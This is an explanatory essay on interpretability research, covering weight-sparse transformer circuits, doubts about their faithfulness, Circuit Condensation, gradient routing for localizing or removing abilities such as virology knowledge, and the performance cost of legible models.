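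To measure the effect, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained masks to find the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or about 86% probability on the right token, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

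One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes, such as neurons and attention channels, joined by 9 nonzero weights. It works as follows:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening quote.
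3. The head copies the second signal from there, which makes the matching quote more likely.

The model still did the task when the researchers ablated everything outside the circuit, and failed when they ablated only the circuit. The two neurons and two attention channels at the circuit's centre have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which are in the circuit. An engineer editing these components could therefore inspect the other 32 connections for possible side effects. In an ordinary network, each neuron has thousands of connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

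Other circuits were less tidy. The main components of one that tracks nested lists have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their simplified account have another 1,217. Even so, they understood this circuit well enough to predict when it would fail. An attention head estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging over the text so far:

depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

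Suppose the model treats a list as nested if the signal is above 0.15. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. With the same two brackets in 20 tokens, the signal falls to 0.1 and the model closes only one. The full sparse model made this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some did on the third. Several of these circuits also described the model incorrectly.

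In one test, the "correct" next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, a rule the model had no reason to learn. Pruning still found about 30 nodes that produced the "correct" word more than 95% of the time. Choosing between "he" and "she" required about 10 nodes.

Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence used for pruning named one man and one woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong on these sentences. An engineer who trusted one of them would edit the components that respond to the wrong name.

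Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The tests also set ablated activations to zero, whereas OpenAI's set them to their average. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful, but it gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post recommends ablating random or deliberately harmful combinations of nodes, as Bushnaq and colleagues do when they decompose a model's weights. Until someone repeats the comparison with stricter pruning, the 16-fold reduction is better evidence that small circuits can do these tasks than that the models use those circuits to do them.

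*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Being able to explain single weights would be especially helpful for model editing.

### Concentrating one behaviour in an existing model

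An engineer who already has a dense model can try Circuit Condensation, the method that gave Senthil Kumar circuits small enough to test exhaustively. It trains the model to perform one chosen behaviour through fewer connections:

1. Rank the connections by their estimated effect on the behaviour.
2. Cut the weakest 30%, so that they carry activations from a corrupted prompt.
3. Train a LoRA adapter to minimize KL(original model, model with the cuts).
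4. Keep the cuts if accuracy on the behaviour stays within 5 percentage points of its original level and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, restore the previous state and try a smaller cut.

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The adapter learns to match the original model's whole output distribution because training it only on right answers could let it relearn the task through the remaining connections.

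Senthil Kumar applied this to four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one a leading search method found in the original model, by an average factor of 8.1. Running the same pruning procedure without training the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, so most of the reduction came from changing the model. For the indirect-object behaviour in GPT-2 small, the circuit shrank from 256 connections to 58.

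The last three columns of the table give the adapted model's median accuracy when intact, without the condensed circuit, and without an equal number of random connections.

| Behaviour | Average reduction in circuit size | Intact | Circuit cut | Random connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 17.7× | 99% | 52% | 98% |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 18.2× | 100% | 0% | 96% |
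| Subject–verb agreement | 5.1× | 74% | 22% | 62% |
| Python documentation | 2.7× | 100% | 0% | 97% |

Chance accuracy is 50% for indirect objects, so cutting the circuit removed nearly all of that ability, even though every other connection still worked. This result is more useful to an engineer than a high faithfulness score because it shows that the rest of the model didn't compensate for the loss. But a precise edit also has to leave other behaviours unchanged, and this test measured only the target behaviour.

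The training itself had side effects. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose by a median of 9% and by about 70% in the worst case. Accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, fell by 5 to 7 points. The 5% limit didn't prevent this because it applied to a separate set of 320 prompts, three-quarters of which were code, maths or sentences like those in the indirect-object task.

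Senthil Kumar didn't test whether later changes to the weights became more precise. The closest evidence is an interchange intervention on the S-inhibition heads, whose signal determines which name GPT-2 small avoids. Swapping that signal changed the answer as predicted in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, compared with 64.5% in the original model. This suggests the signal became easier to control, but Senthil Kumar warns that circuit size may affect the comparison. The comparison also doesn't measure side effects.

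### Choosing where an ability will form

Gradient routing avoids the search for components altogether. Locate-then-update uses the same mask for every training example. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, instead vary the mask with the data, so that examples of one kind train only a region the engineer has chosen. For an activation a and a mask value m, the model passes on

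m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the gradient. The sum is always a, so the mask doesn't change what the model computes on that example. It changes only how much the example trains the weights that produce a, which is fully if m is 1 and not at all if m is 0.

Suppose two neurons start at zero and must together add 4 to the logit of the right word in texts about viruses. An engineer wants to be able to remove this ability later by deleting neuron 1, so she trains only that neuron on texts she has labelled as virology.

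| Training | Neuron 1 adds | Neuron 2 adds | Left after deleting neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Routed, every virology text labelled | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Routed, half of them labelled | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

In the last row, neuron 1 learns from all the texts and neuron 2 learns only from the unlabelled half, so neuron 1 learns twice as fast. If the engineer had discarded the labelled texts, the model would still have learned the full 4 from the unlabelled ones. Cloud and colleagues use the term absorption for this tendency of the chosen region to take over related learning that nobody routed there.

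Researchers trained a language model with 303 million parameters, routing only the word "California" to a single number in the residual stream. After training, that number was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas". Raising it made the model write about California, so the researchers could steer the model without searching for a direction.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. They then deleted those neurons, trained the model briefly on general text to repair it, and tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two examples. The table shows how much higher the model's loss was than before the deletion.

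| Text | Just after deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.687 | +0.182 |
| Virology, leaving out the 20 routed words | +1.638 | +0.171 |
| General web text | +1.939 | +0.032 |

The neurons mattered for more than virology, since deleting them at first damaged predictions on general text even more. The lasting damage was greater on virology text. The rise of 0.182 there means that the typical probability of the right next token was about 17% lower, compared with 3% lower on general text. The small difference between the first two rows shows that the model lost more than the 20 words. But it kept much of its ability to predict virology text, so the removal was partial.

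A simpler method is to discard the unwanted training data. Cloud and colleagues compared this with routing when trying to remove a 28-million-parameter model's ability to handle stories about forests and trees. Routing removed the ability more thoroughly when they labelled only some of those stories, but discarding was more robust to retraining when they labelled all of them. Routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data they routed. An engineer with complete labels would therefore do better to discard the unwanted data.

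### The cost of a legible model

The main objection to these methods is that a model trained to be easy to understand may perform worse than the one people use, or work differently from it. Researchers working on weight-sparse transformers largely accept the first point. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers haven't gotten past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of these researchers, describes having to train special models as a downside they accept because it makes the circuits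 so clean.

They propose studying sparse models and applying the findings to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activations into the other's. In the string-closing task, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single quote where it should have written a double one. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These are early results from models with four layers, but they answer the second half of the objection directly because they test the explanation on the dense model itself.

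The second half matters less for Circuit Condensation and gradient routing if the engineer plans to use the model she has trained, because her explanation then has to describe only that model. She still has to decide whether easier changes are worth the lost performance, and a 9% rise in perplexity is a large loss to accept for one edit that she could perhaps make by fine-tuning.

Milder constraints may reduce performance less. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, make only the attention layers of an existing model sparse and report that this preserves its pretraining loss. According to Senthil Kumar, the resulting circuits have up to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues caution against treating such circuits as complete explanations.

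*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each MLP layer in its main model has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 with the largest activations can affect the output for any one token. Another language model wrote a description of each neuron and used it to predict which texts would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Forcing a neuron associated with hunger to a strongly negative value made the model much less likely to continue "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" with "eat".

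Their model needed eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense one to reach the same loss. Across 35 models, they found that

loss ≈ 1.696 × (width)^−0.038 × (active neurons)^−0.015

where width is the number of MLP neurons divided by the size of the residual stream. On this formula, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. That would be a far smaller price than weight sparsity demands, but all 35 models have five layers and learned only from short children's stories.
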